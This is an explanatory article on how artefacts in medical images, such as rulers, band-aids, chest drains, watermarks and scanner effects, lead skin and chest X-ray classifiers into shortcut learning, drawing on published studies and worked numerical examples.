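# Artefacts in medical images that mislead classifiers: rulers, band-aids, skin markings, watermarks and scanner effects

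## How a classifier comes to rely on something other than the disease

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease. Most are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of past images with known diagnoses. Those images also contain features that are not part of the disease. Dermatologists lay rulers beside moles to record their size, hospitals stamp text onto X-rays, and each make of scanner has its own typical brightness. When one of these features appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, a network can learn to rely on it instead of the disease. The network then makes errors on images where that link does not hold.

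A dataset artefact is a feature of the images that is not part of the disease but correlates with the disease's label in the dataset. Radiologists use "artefact" differently, to mean a flaw in how an image formed, such as blur from a patient's movement or streaks around a metal implant. A ruler is not an artefact in that sense, because the camera recorded it accurately. Metal streaks are always an artefact to a radiologist, but they are a dataset artefact only if they appear more or less often in patients with the disease than in those without it.

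A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a network, that relies on an artefact in the images and fails where the artefact's correlation with the disease is absent or reversed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes shortcuts from artefacts, and lists other names for the problem, including "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour". The second name comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions but was picking up cues from people's faces.

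### Learning from images and labels

Developers usually split their images into three parts (Kooi, 2022, *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*). They fit the network to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and report final performance on the test set.

The chest X-ray classifier that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built for their *CheXpert* dataset is a typical case. The network takes in an X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels and returns a probability for each of 14 findings. The labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for mentions of each finding. An error score called cross-entropy measures how far the probabilities are from the labels. If the network gives a finding the probability p, the score is −ln p when the finding is labelled present and −ln(1 − p) when it is labelled absent, so a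 confident wrong answer raises the score far more than a less confident one. Training adjusts the network's weights, a few images at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average score.

The score depends only on the label and the predicted probability, and the network receives no information about what defines the disease. Using any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label lowers the score, whether the pattern shows diseased tissue or a plastic tube.

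Much of the research on dataset artefacts in medicine uses the same few public image collections:

- **ISIC**, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, holds over 1.2 million skin images, of which more than 120,000 are public dermoscopic images according to *IMA++* (2025); dermoscopy is photography of skin lesions through a magnifying, illuminated lens, and ISIC explains that it removes the skin's surface reflection so that deeper layers show.
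- **CheXpert** contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital.
- **NIH-CXR14**, from the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients.
- **PadChest** contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays from one hospital in Alicante, Spain, and Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, already warned that models exploit tubes, catheters and the patient's position.
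- **HyperKvasir** contains 10,662 labelled images from endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the digestive tract.

### An invented example: rulers and melanoma

Suppose a skin clinic has 1,000 photographs, half of melanomas (the deadliest skin cancer) and half of benign moles. The numbers in this example are invented. The clinic's doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

| | With ruler | Without ruler | Total |
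|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Benign mole | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Share that are melanoma | 86% | 31% | 50% |

The rule "a ruler means melanoma" uses no information about the skin. It correctly classifies 300 of 500 melanomas and 450 of 500 moles, an accuracy of 75%. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 90%.

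Many studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off developers choose for flagging disease. For the ruler rule, if one melanoma and one mole are picked at random, only the melanoma has a ruler in 54% of pairs, and both or neither have one in 42%. The AUROC is therefore 0.54 plus half of 0.42, which is 0.75.

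Training pushes a network to rely on rulers because doing so lowers its error score. A network that gives every photograph a 50% probability of disease has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. If it gives 86% when there is a ruler and 31% when there is none, the average falls to 0.54. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe this in terms of calibration, which means that a classifier's probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Ordinary training calibrates a network separately for images with and without the artefact, each to its own rate of disease in the training set.

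A real network would also learn something from the lesion itself, and the ruler would then shift the probability it assigns. Rulers appear beside 60% of these melanomas and 10% of these moles. If rulers are otherwise unrelated to how a lesion looks, a ruler multiplies the odds of melanoma by 6, and the lack of one multiplies them by 0.44. A benign mole whose appearance warrants a 30% probability of melanoma would get 72% with a ruler beside it, and a melanoma whose appearance warrants 60% would get 40% without one. With a 50% cut-off, the network would misclassify both.

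If the classifier is moved to a clinic whose doctors put a ruler beside half of the melanomas and half of the moles, the ruler rule gets half of each group right, so its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.5. The learned probabilities of 86% and 31% now give an average cross-entropy of 0.91, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The link between rulers and melanoma can also reverse. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates shortcut learning with a correlation that is positive in the training data and negative at test time. In a clinic that put rulers beside 300 of its 500 moles and 50 of its 500 melanomas, the ruler rule would be right 25% of the time.

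Kina and Petersen trained a network to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on CheXpert images chosen so that three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain (the tube that treats the condition) and three quarters of the other cases had none. The AUROC was 0.995 on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.23 on images with only one of them. In that second group, the network usually scored a patient who had a drain but no pneumothorax above one who had a pneumothorax but no drain.

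### What turns an artefact into a shortcut

An artefact can mislead a classifier only if it is visible in the image and correlates with the label. A network that receives only pixels cannot use a patient's postcode, even if postcode correlates with skin cancer, and it cannot use a mark that disappears when developers shrink the picture. Rulers that appeared beside half of the malignant lesions and half of the benign ones would not help the network lower its training error.

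Whether a classifier relies on an artefact also depends on how easy the artefact is to learn compared with the disease. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested this with pairs of small pictures stacked one above the other. The network was meant to learn whether the lower picture showed a coat or a dress. The upper picture was irrelevant to that task but matched the lower one perfectly. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to tell apart than clothing, the network ignored the clothes, and its accuracy was 51% with the upper half blanked out. When the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to tell apart than clothing, accuracy on the same test was 99%.

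Murali and colleagues measured ease by prediction depth, the number of a network's layers an image must pass through before its classification settles. The average was 2.2 layers for the digits, 3.9 for the clothes and 6.8 for the vehicles. They found the same pattern in a much deeper network trained on NIH-CXR14 to detect pneumothorax, where the average depth was 53 when all the diseased patients had chest drains and 75 when none did.

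A classifier can even favour an easy feature over a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they separately varied two properties of a feature: its predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. When one feature was right 90% of the time and another only 85%, networks still relied too heavily on the second if its signal was made 64 times as strong. Deeper networks showed this bias more, and purely linear models showed hardly any. In a test with images, a standard image network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Timing is part of the reason. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), when the spurious feature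 is frequent and strong, its contribution to the network's output settles much faster than that of the true feature, so it dominates early training.

Researchers disagree about whether an artefact must be easier to learn than the true feature to do harm. Murali and colleagues hold that it must. Kina and Petersen see no reason why a network would fail to use a feature that it can identify and that correlates with the label. They found this behaviour even in foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, to which developers add only a small final classifier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also reports that shortcuts can arise when the artefact is not inherently easier to learn.

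The design of the stacked pictures probably explains much of the gap. A coat and a dress are always distinguishable, so a network that has learned to tell them apart gains nothing from the vehicles above. Early melanoma is seldom so clear, and wherever the lesion leaves some doubt, using the ruler still lowers the training error, even if the network learns to do so late in training. On this reading, a network will rely to some extent on an artefact that is visible and correlated with the diagnosis, and how much depends largely on how easy the artefact is to learn.

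### Why an ordinary test does not reveal a shortcut

In the experiment with stacked pictures, both networks, including the one that had learned nothing about clothes, scored above 99% on new pairs made the same way as the training pairs. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same artefacts in the same proportions. The ruler rule would score 75% on another 1,000 photographs from the first clinic, so its developers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

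Averages can also hide large differences between devices. Kooi gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 100% on images from one manufacturer's device and 50% on images from another's. If 90% of the test images come from the first device, the overall sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the opposite mix, it would be 55%.

Testing at a second hospital is a partial remedy, because some correlations come from medical practices that hospitals share. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains in many hospitals, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that treatment devices naturally correlate with the disease label. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a pneumothorax classifier on CheXpert and tested it on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14.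 When half of the pneumothorax patients in the test had drains, the AUROC was 0.81 on CheXpert and 0.74 on NIH-CXR14. That drop shows that the collections differ in some way, but not that drains affect the classifier. Testing patients with and without drains separately suggested that they do. On CheXpert the AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 0.77 when none had; on NIH-CXR14 it was 0.81 and 0.66.

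The drain-free images are an example of a clean test set, one without the artefact. A biased test set contains the artefact, placed so that it no longer indicates the correct class, for instance by adding it to every image. A classifier that follows the ruler rule labels every lesion benign when there are no rulers, missing all the melanomas, and labels every mole malignant when every photograph contains one.

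In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) inserted an artificial artefact into a small share of the training images of a single class. They then trained a network and tested it on clean images and on images that all carried the artefact.

| Dataset | Artefact inserted in training | Accuracy, clean test | Accuracy, biased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas | 87% | 28% |
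| HyperKvasir | Timestamp in 10% of diseased cases | 97% | 60% |
| CheXpert | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | 81% | 42% |

Networks of the same design, trained without the inserted artefacts, scored 88%, 97% and 82% on clean images. Testing only on clean images would therefore have revealed almost no problem. Most of the diseased images in training had no artefact, so the networks also had to learn signs of the disease itself, and they used those signs when the artefact was missing.

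Accuracy on a biased test set could also fall because the black circle covers part of the lesion. The direction of the errors helps to distinguish this from reliance on the circle. In training, only melanoma images had carried the circle. The network labelled 2% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma on clean skin images, and 85% when the circle was added.

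## How artefacts are classified

Pahde and colleagues classify artefacts by whether they can be outlined in an image and by whether they have a medical meaning. A developer can outline the timestamp that Pahde and colleagues inserted into images and paint over it. The extra brightness they inserted needs a different correction because it changes every pixel.

### Two distinctions and four cells

A localisable artefact, such as a ruler, a band-aid or a text label, has pixels that a person can outline. A diffuse artefact, such as a shift in colour, brightness or noise, covers the whole image and can't be isolated this way. This limits the choice of remedy, because some methods train a network to ignore chosen pixels and need a mask, a second image marking where the artefact lies. Pahde and colleagues gave no results for one such method on the brightened X-rays because they considered that artefact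 impossible to localise.

Artefacts also differ in whether they are clinically meaningful. A clinically meaningful marker is a mark or device that is present because of a clinician's suspicion or treatment and is not itself a sign of the disease. Ink that a dermatologist draws on the skin is one, because it is there when a doctor has found a mole worth marking, whereas a watermark that a device prints on its images is unrelated to the medical task. The ink still has no causal effect on the diagnosis, since washing it off would not make a melanoma benign. Chest drains and pacemakers are also clinically meaningful markers, although "no causal effect" describes a drain less well because the drain changes the lung.

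Pahde and colleagues state the two distinctions separately. Neither determines the other, so together they give four cells:

| | Localisable | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinical meaning** | Watermark printed by a device | Brightness typical of one scanner |
| **Clinical meaning** | Ink drawn on the skin | Motion blur from a patient's tremor |

Motion blur, the least familiar of these, occurs when a patient moves during an MRI scan, which takes minutes. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that tremor can cause such blur in people with Parkinson's disease, and that people with dementia may be less able to follow the instruction to lie still. A network trained to recognise either disease from brain scans could therefore do well by measuring blur. The blur comes directly from the illness, not from a clinician, so it is not a marker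 in the sense above.

Blur caused by tremor can reflect a real sign of Parkinson's disease, but a doctor can see a tremor without a scanner, and a network that relied on blur would miss patients who lie still and flag healthy people who fidget. A patient's position during an X-ray also has a clinical meaning and affects the whole image. People too ill to stand have their X-rays taken in bed, which changes how the entire chest looks.

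Whether a feature counts as an artefact depends on the task. A chest drain is an artefact for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, but the target for one that checks whether drains are in the right place. The same is true of exam-style questions about medical images, which researchers use to test models that take in both pictures and text. A chest drain may be the subject of one question and give away the answer to another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited such questions in *MedQA-MM*. They screened 1,347 candidate cases for devices and other traces of treatment, and confirmed only 9 as shortcut risks, with 48 borderline.

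The presence of an artefact does not show that a model relies on it. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and other drawn hints from 200 images. Some models that had often mentioned the hints in their explanations lost little accuracy, while one version of the Qwen3.5 model lost 3.75 percentage points.

### Overlap and entanglement

Pahde and colleagues name two complications that the grid does not capture. One is that an artefact can overlap the evidence for the disease, so masking it also removes part of that evidence. The overlap varies between images. A developer can crop out a ruler at the edge of the frame, but blanking one that touches the mole hides part of the mole's border, which dermatologists check for irregularity. A diffuse artefact always overlaps the lesion because it covers the whole image.

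Entanglement arises inside the network. Each layer turns the image into a set of numbers, called activations, and a feature such as "brown pigment" often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The directions for two features may lie close together. In melanoma detection, for example, Pahde and colleagues write that the representation of colour patterns that indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

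Collateral damage is the loss of valid diagnostic features when developers make a model ignore an artefact. Suppose a developer deletes the direction for skin tone from a network's activations. If the direction for lesion colour is at right angles to it, the network keeps all of its information about lesion colour. If the angle is 60 degrees, the lesion-colour direction keeps 87% of its length, and at 30 degrees it keeps only half (the fraction is the sine of the angle). Making a model ignore a band-aid can cause collateral damage even when the band-aid lies well clear of the mole, if the network represents their colours in similar ways.

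Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use "feature entanglement" for an effect that arises before any network exists. In their example, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so location affects how advanced the disease looks. Separating features inside the network would not undo this.

### How an artefact comes to correlate with the diagnosis

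Most of the artefacts in medical images reach the label by one of three causal routes, in which each arrow runs from cause to effect:

- Disease → a doctor's suspicion or treatment → a mark or device in the image.
- Hospital → scanner, and also hospital → how common the disease is.
- Curators' choice of sources → how the images look, and also → which diagnosis they carry.

Jones and Glocker give a general condition for a dataset to be free of such bias. They split the information in an image into x_Z, the visible effects of the disease, and x_A, the information that indicates the patient's group. The dataset is unbiased if p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A), where y is the label. This means that once the visible effects of the disease are known, knowing the group does not help predict the label. They had groups such as sex and race in mind, but the condition applies equally well when the group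 is all images from one scanner or all images with a drain.

**Suspicion and treatment.** Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, analyse skin lesions with a causal diagram. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, a worrying appearance leads a doctor to take a biopsy, and the biopsy result becomes the label. The doctor's suspicion also leads to rulers and ink in the image. It also determines which lesions enter the dataset, so a collection with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general.

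*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* mentions classifiers that learned to use heart monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Lin and colleagues describe how an ultrasound operator finds the right view of a fetus, freezes the picture and only then adds text and measuring marks called calipers. These annotations therefore indicate which view the picture shows.

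*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation world-induced if it exists before anyone collects a dataset, and sampling-induced if the collection process creates it. Correlations that come from clinical suspicion and treatment are mostly world-induced, and gathering more images in the same way does not weaken them.

**Hospitals.** Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of these images, 34.2% from Mount Sinai and 1.2% from NIH were labelled as showing pneumonia. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays. Ranking patients by their hospital's rate of pneumonia, without looking at the images, gave an AUROC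 of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained on both hospitals got much of its apparent skill from telling them apart, since it scored 0.931 on the combined set but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

To test this directly, Zech and colleagues then drew five groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at one hospital relative to the other. When it was equally common at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they made it much more common at Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise at the original hospitals is clear.

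Part of the gap between the hospitals came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Jones and Glocker would call this an annotation disparity, as opposed to a prevalence disparity, in which the disease really is more common in one group. Developers can correct a prevalence disparity by choosing images so that each hospital contributes the same share of cases. This does not fix inconsistent labels, and Castro and colleagues note that someone may have to relabel some of the images.

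**Curation.** Curators can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in any hospital. If they take every diseased image from one archive and every healthy image from another, any consistent difference between the archives separates the two classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the way researchers had collected COVID-19 training data was nearly ideal for teaching classifiers shortcuts. Classifiers trained on this data appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals.

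Careful curation can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the property correlates with the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast both correlated with the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Two of those three drew on several institutions, so combining hospitals is not enough to produce a shortcut. The sources must also differ in how often they supply each diagnosis.

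Selection can have the same effect within a single hospital. Castro and colleagues explain that two unrelated things can become correlated when inclusion depends on both the image and the diagnosis. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has photographs of 100 melanomas and 900 benign moles, with a ruler in 40% of each. Curators keep every melanoma because melanomas are scarce, but discard three quarters of the moles with rulers because they have plenty of tidier pictures. Of the 130 remaining photographs with a ruler, 40 (31%) show melanoma, compared with 60 of the 600 without one (10%). Before the selection, 10% of the photographs showed melanoma, with or without a ruler.

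### Other schemes and what they are for

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, proposed the Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy, or MICCAT. It covers patient characteristics as well as artefacts, and sorts all of them by where they come from:

| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Age, sex, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Properties of the organs, variations of the disease |
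| Environment | External | Text tags, hospital devices |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, differences in intensity |

MICCAT helps researchers decide what to test. Juodelyte and colleagues used it to choose four confounders for a comparison of pretrained networks: a text tag, two changes in noise and the patient's sex. MICCAT also encourages researchers to look for the cause behind a demographic difference. In dermoscopy, for instance, ethnicity may stand in for skin colour, and a developer who knows this can correct for skin colour itself.

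The external and imaging categories roughly match the division between localisable and diffuse artefacts, but MICCAT does not separate artefacts by clinical meaning. It classes both a hospital's text tag and a chest drain as external, although only the drain will correlate with a collapsed lung almost anywhere. It also classes motion blur as an environment-level feature, even when the patient's tremor causes it. MICCAT is therefore less useful for predicting whether a correlation will hold at another hospital.

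*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) treats extent as a scale from local to global. Logos, watermarks and hospital marks are at the local end, and the patient's position, the type of imaging device and the size of the image are at the global end. The scale was meant to define where the paper's own remedy applies, which is a network that finds and repaints a small share of each image. The method relies on the assumption that shortcuts are smaller than the true signs of the disease.

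Some cases fit a scale better than a yes-or-no division. A text watermark that stretches across the whole picture has an outline, but painting over it would affect much of the image, and the remedy recovered less accuracy for such a watermark than for a single logo. The size of the disease also matters. The assumption that the disease is larger than the artefact fails for some early lung tumours, which can be smaller than the letter in the corner of the X-ray.

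A third approach sorts artefacts by the depth at which a network responds to them. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses probes, small classifiers attached to successive layers of a network, to measure how confidently each layer can already predict the label. The effect of noise spread over the whole image appeared in earlier layers than the effect of a small red square. This scheme is meant to help developers choose which layers to correct.

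### Hard cases

If a clinic measures every lesion, its rulers have no clinical meaning and do not correlate with the diagnosis. If its doctors measure only the lesions that worry them, the ruler belongs in the same cell as ink, and Lin and colleagues group the two together as traces of a suspected diagnosis. How much information the ruler adds depends on what the doctor knew. If the doctor's suspicion came entirely from what the photograph shows, a perfect reader of the lesion would learn nothing from the ruler, and Jones and Glocker's condition would hold, although a real network would still gain from the ruler because it reads lesions imperfectly.

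Doctors also ask whether a mole has grown or bled, which a single photograph does not record. When those answers lead a doctor to add a ruler, the ruler carries extra information about the diagnosis. It is still a poor basis for a classifier meant to help decide which moles are suspicious, because doctors add the ruler only once they are already suspicious.

Some dermoscopic photographs have a black surround because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular. The surround has no clinical meaning, and it is localisable because a person can outline it. It can fill much of the image and cover the edge of a large lesion, so overlap is a risk. In MICCAT it could count as external, because it is a visible element in the picture, or as imaging, because the equipment produces it. A person's outline may differ from what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues found that their networks relied mainly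 on the surround's circular border rather than the whole black area.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards at Mount Sinai from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no errors. They discovered the reason only when they looked through the images. The departments used devices from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted greyscale, with air appearing white, and a text label giving the side of the body and the word "portable". The same device had produced both a localisable artefact, the text, and a diffuse one, the inversion.

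The word "portable" also has a clinical meaning, since staff use portable scanners for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. In these images it was associated with less pneumonia, rather than more as its meaning would suggest, because the text came from the emergency department, where 32.8% of patients had pneumonia, compared with 41.1% on the wards. A label's meaning is therefore not enough to predict the direction of its correlation.

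In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied PadChest images from Philips and Imaging Dynamics machines. In their training images, 0.64% of the Philips X-rays showed a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics ones. The Imaging Dynamics images also had noise and an "R" in the corner, the usual mark for the patient's right side.

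Pedersen and colleagues attached probes at different depths of MedCLIP, a network that other researchers had pretrained on medical images and reports. They measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third of the network's 16 blocks. This resembled the early response to synthetic noise, but they still could not say whether the artefact was diffuse or localised, because the "R" alone could act as a localised artefact.

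There are two other reasons to doubt the evidence from depth. The test set had only four pneumothorax cases from Imaging Dynamics machines. Confidence also rose at blocks 4 to 6 and again at block 13 when the task was to detect an enlarged heart, even though that condition was about equally common on both machines. Covering the letter and repeating the measurement would be a more direct test. Until then, it is safer to treat the noise and the letter as two artefacts that happen to come from one machine.

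The "R" can become associated with the label for different reasons. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* used a heatmap, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a model's output, to examine a COVID-19 classifier and found that it relied heavily on an "R". The paper suggests that newer machines might include the letter more often, or that hospitals in a badly affected region might use machines that add it automatically. In either case, the letter has no clinical meaning. The "R" could also have been a by-product of treatment. The paper notes that COVID-19 patients often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector.

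Heatmaps do not always show whether an artefact is localisable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that signs of shortcut learning in CheXpert were spread over many regions of the image, but cautions that this does not prove the artefact is diffuse. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which does not always appear in the same place, so combining results from many patients could make localised features look spread out.

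### Where each artefact belongs

The assumed task in the table is to detect a disease, except for the ultrasound marks, where it is to recognise the view. The MICCAT column extends the definitions of Juodelyte and colleagues to artefacts they did not list.

| Artefact | Extent | Clinical meaning | MICCAT category | Likely link to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Localisable | Yes, if doctors measure selectively | External | Suspicion of melanoma |
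| Skin ink | Localisable | Yes | External | Suspicion of melanoma |
| Band-aid | Localisable | None known | External | Mostly beside benign lesions, probably through curation |
| Black circle | Localisable | No | External or imaging | Device or hospital |
| Hair | Localisable | No | Anatomical | Differences between patients, such as age |
| Watermark, logo or timestamp | Localisable | No | External | Hospital or curation |
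| "R" or metal side marker | Localisable | Usually not | External | Hospital, possibly the patient's position |
| "Portable" label | Localisable | Yes | External | Severity of illness, hospital department |
| Ultrasound text and calipers | Localisable | Yes | External | Added once the operator has found the right view |
| Chest drain | Localisable | Yes | External | Treatment of pneumothorax |
| Pacemaker | Localisable | Yes | External | Treatment, more common with enlarged hearts |
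| Heart-monitor cables | Localisable | Yes | External | Monitoring of ill patients |
| Endoscope insertion tube | Localisable | No | External | Visible mostly in images without abnormalities |
| Brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour | Diffuse | No | Imaging | Hospital or curation |
| Scanner noise | Diffuse | No | Imaging | Hospital or curation |
| Inverted greyscale | Diffuse | No | Imaging | Hospital department |
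| Motion blur from tremor | Diffuse | Yes | Imaging | Symptom of the disease |
| Patient's position | Diffuse | Yes | Imaging | Severity of illness or treatment |

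## Rulers, band-aids, text and watermarks

Localisable artefacts are easier to study than diffuse ones because researchers can add or remove them without changing the rest of the image. They paste in a ruler or paint over one, then compare the network's predictions before and after. The lesion is the same both times, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit.

### Rulers and scale bars

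Skin images can contain scale bars as well as the rulers that doctors lay beside worrying lesions. Scale bars show the lesion's size and differ between makers of dermoscopy equipment. Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group*, note that photographs taken for research and clinical trials often include a label or ruler that identifies the patient. Such a ruler is part of the study's routine and doesn't indicate that a doctor found the lesion suspicious.

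In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved melanoma recognition network trained on more than 150,000 images. They used dermoscopic images of 130 lesions, 107 of them nevi (benign moles) and 23 melanomas. They then made six copies of this set, digitally added a different manufacturer's scale bar to the images in each copy, and ran all 910 images through the network.

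Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUROC of 0.953. Four of the six bars reduced the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. The network correctly classified 94 of the 107 nevi as benign without a bar, 47 with the mildest of those four bars, and none with the worst. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7% (20 to 22 of the 23 melanomas), so the network missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that made it flag every nevus. The study had too few melanomas to rule out a moderate change in sensitivity, but the loss of specificity is far too large to be due to chance.

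The AUROC fell significantly with only two bars, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two bars therefore greatly reduced the specificity without significantly changing how well the network ranked melanomas above nevi. These bars probably raised the scores of nearly all lesions, so that most nevi crossed the fixed cut-off for flagging melanoma. A clinic that used such a bar in every image could compensate by raising the cut-off. This would not work if only some images had the bar, because a nevus with it might score higher than a melanoma without it. No cut-off would help with the bar that reduced the AUROC to 0.520, because the scores then barely distinguished melanomas from nevi.

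Scale bars from different manufacturers look much alike to people, but their effects on the network differed greatly, possibly because of its training data. Doctors may switch some bars on only for worrying lesions, while other devices add theirs to every picture. Visibility could matter too, because networks usually receive images only a few hundred pixels wide, and fine, pale ticks may disappear at that size while thick, dark ones remain visible. A bar might also change the score because nothing like it appeared in the training images. Counting how often each bar accompanied each diagnosis in the 150,000 training images would show whether the training data explain the difference. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for a network, unless developers take specific measures to counter their effect.

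### Band-aids and coloured patches

Many benign lesions in the ISIC archive have brightly coloured ellipses beside them. Pahde and colleagues call these band-aids, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, call them colour calibration charts, which photographers use to correct a picture's colours. The difference matters for classification because a calibration chart has no clinical meaning, but a band-aid could cover a biopsy wound, which would suggest that a doctor had found the lesion suspicious.

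The counts suggest that the patches have no clinical meaning. Nauta and colleagues retrieved 21,804 images from the archive and found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. If the patches covered biopsy wounds, some should appear beside malignant lesions, since doctors biopsy those too.

Nauta and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. They started from VGG16, a standard pretrained image network, and adjusted only its final layers. The network could therefore rely on the patches without learning new visual features. They flagged a lesion as malignant when its predicted probability exceeded 40%, a low cut-off that favours sensitivity.

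To remove a patch, they masked it and had a second network fill the hole with plausible skin, a technique called inpainting. They slightly enlarged the masks because some had left a rim of colour visible, from which the inpainting network might have rebuilt the patch. For the opposite test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images where a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

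They also trained a corrected network of the same design on images from which they had removed all the patches:

| Test images | Measure | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | Sensitivity | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Whole test set | Specificity | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign, with their patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
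| The same images, patch removed | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, unaltered | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original network correctly flagged 320 of the 361 malignant lesions. Inserting a patch made it miss 251 of those 320 (78%), or 69.5% of all the malignant lesions.

In an ordinary test, the original network's specificity would be 75.0%, an average of 99.9% on benign lesions with patches and 53.7% on those without. A clinic that never used patches would therefore get false alarms on nearly half of its benign lesions. This harm is probably more common in practice than the missed cancers, which require a patch beside a malignant lesion.

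The patches account for only part of the gap between 99.9% and 53.7%. When Nauta and colleagues removed them by inpainting, specificity fell only to 78.8%, and they suggest that patches tend to accompany lesions that are more clearly benign. Inpainting itself probably explains little of the change, because painting over random ellipses in images that had never had a patch moved specificity only from 53.7% to 55.9%.

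The correction worked well on benign lesions, where removing the patch changed almost nothing. It worked less well on malignant lesions, where inserting a patch still changed the classification of 33.5% of them, although the corrected network had never seen a patch in training. To check whether the patches were hiding useful skin, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same areas instead, which caused no large drops in the predicted probability. They tentatively suggest that the patches made the predictions unreliable because they were unlike anything in the training images.

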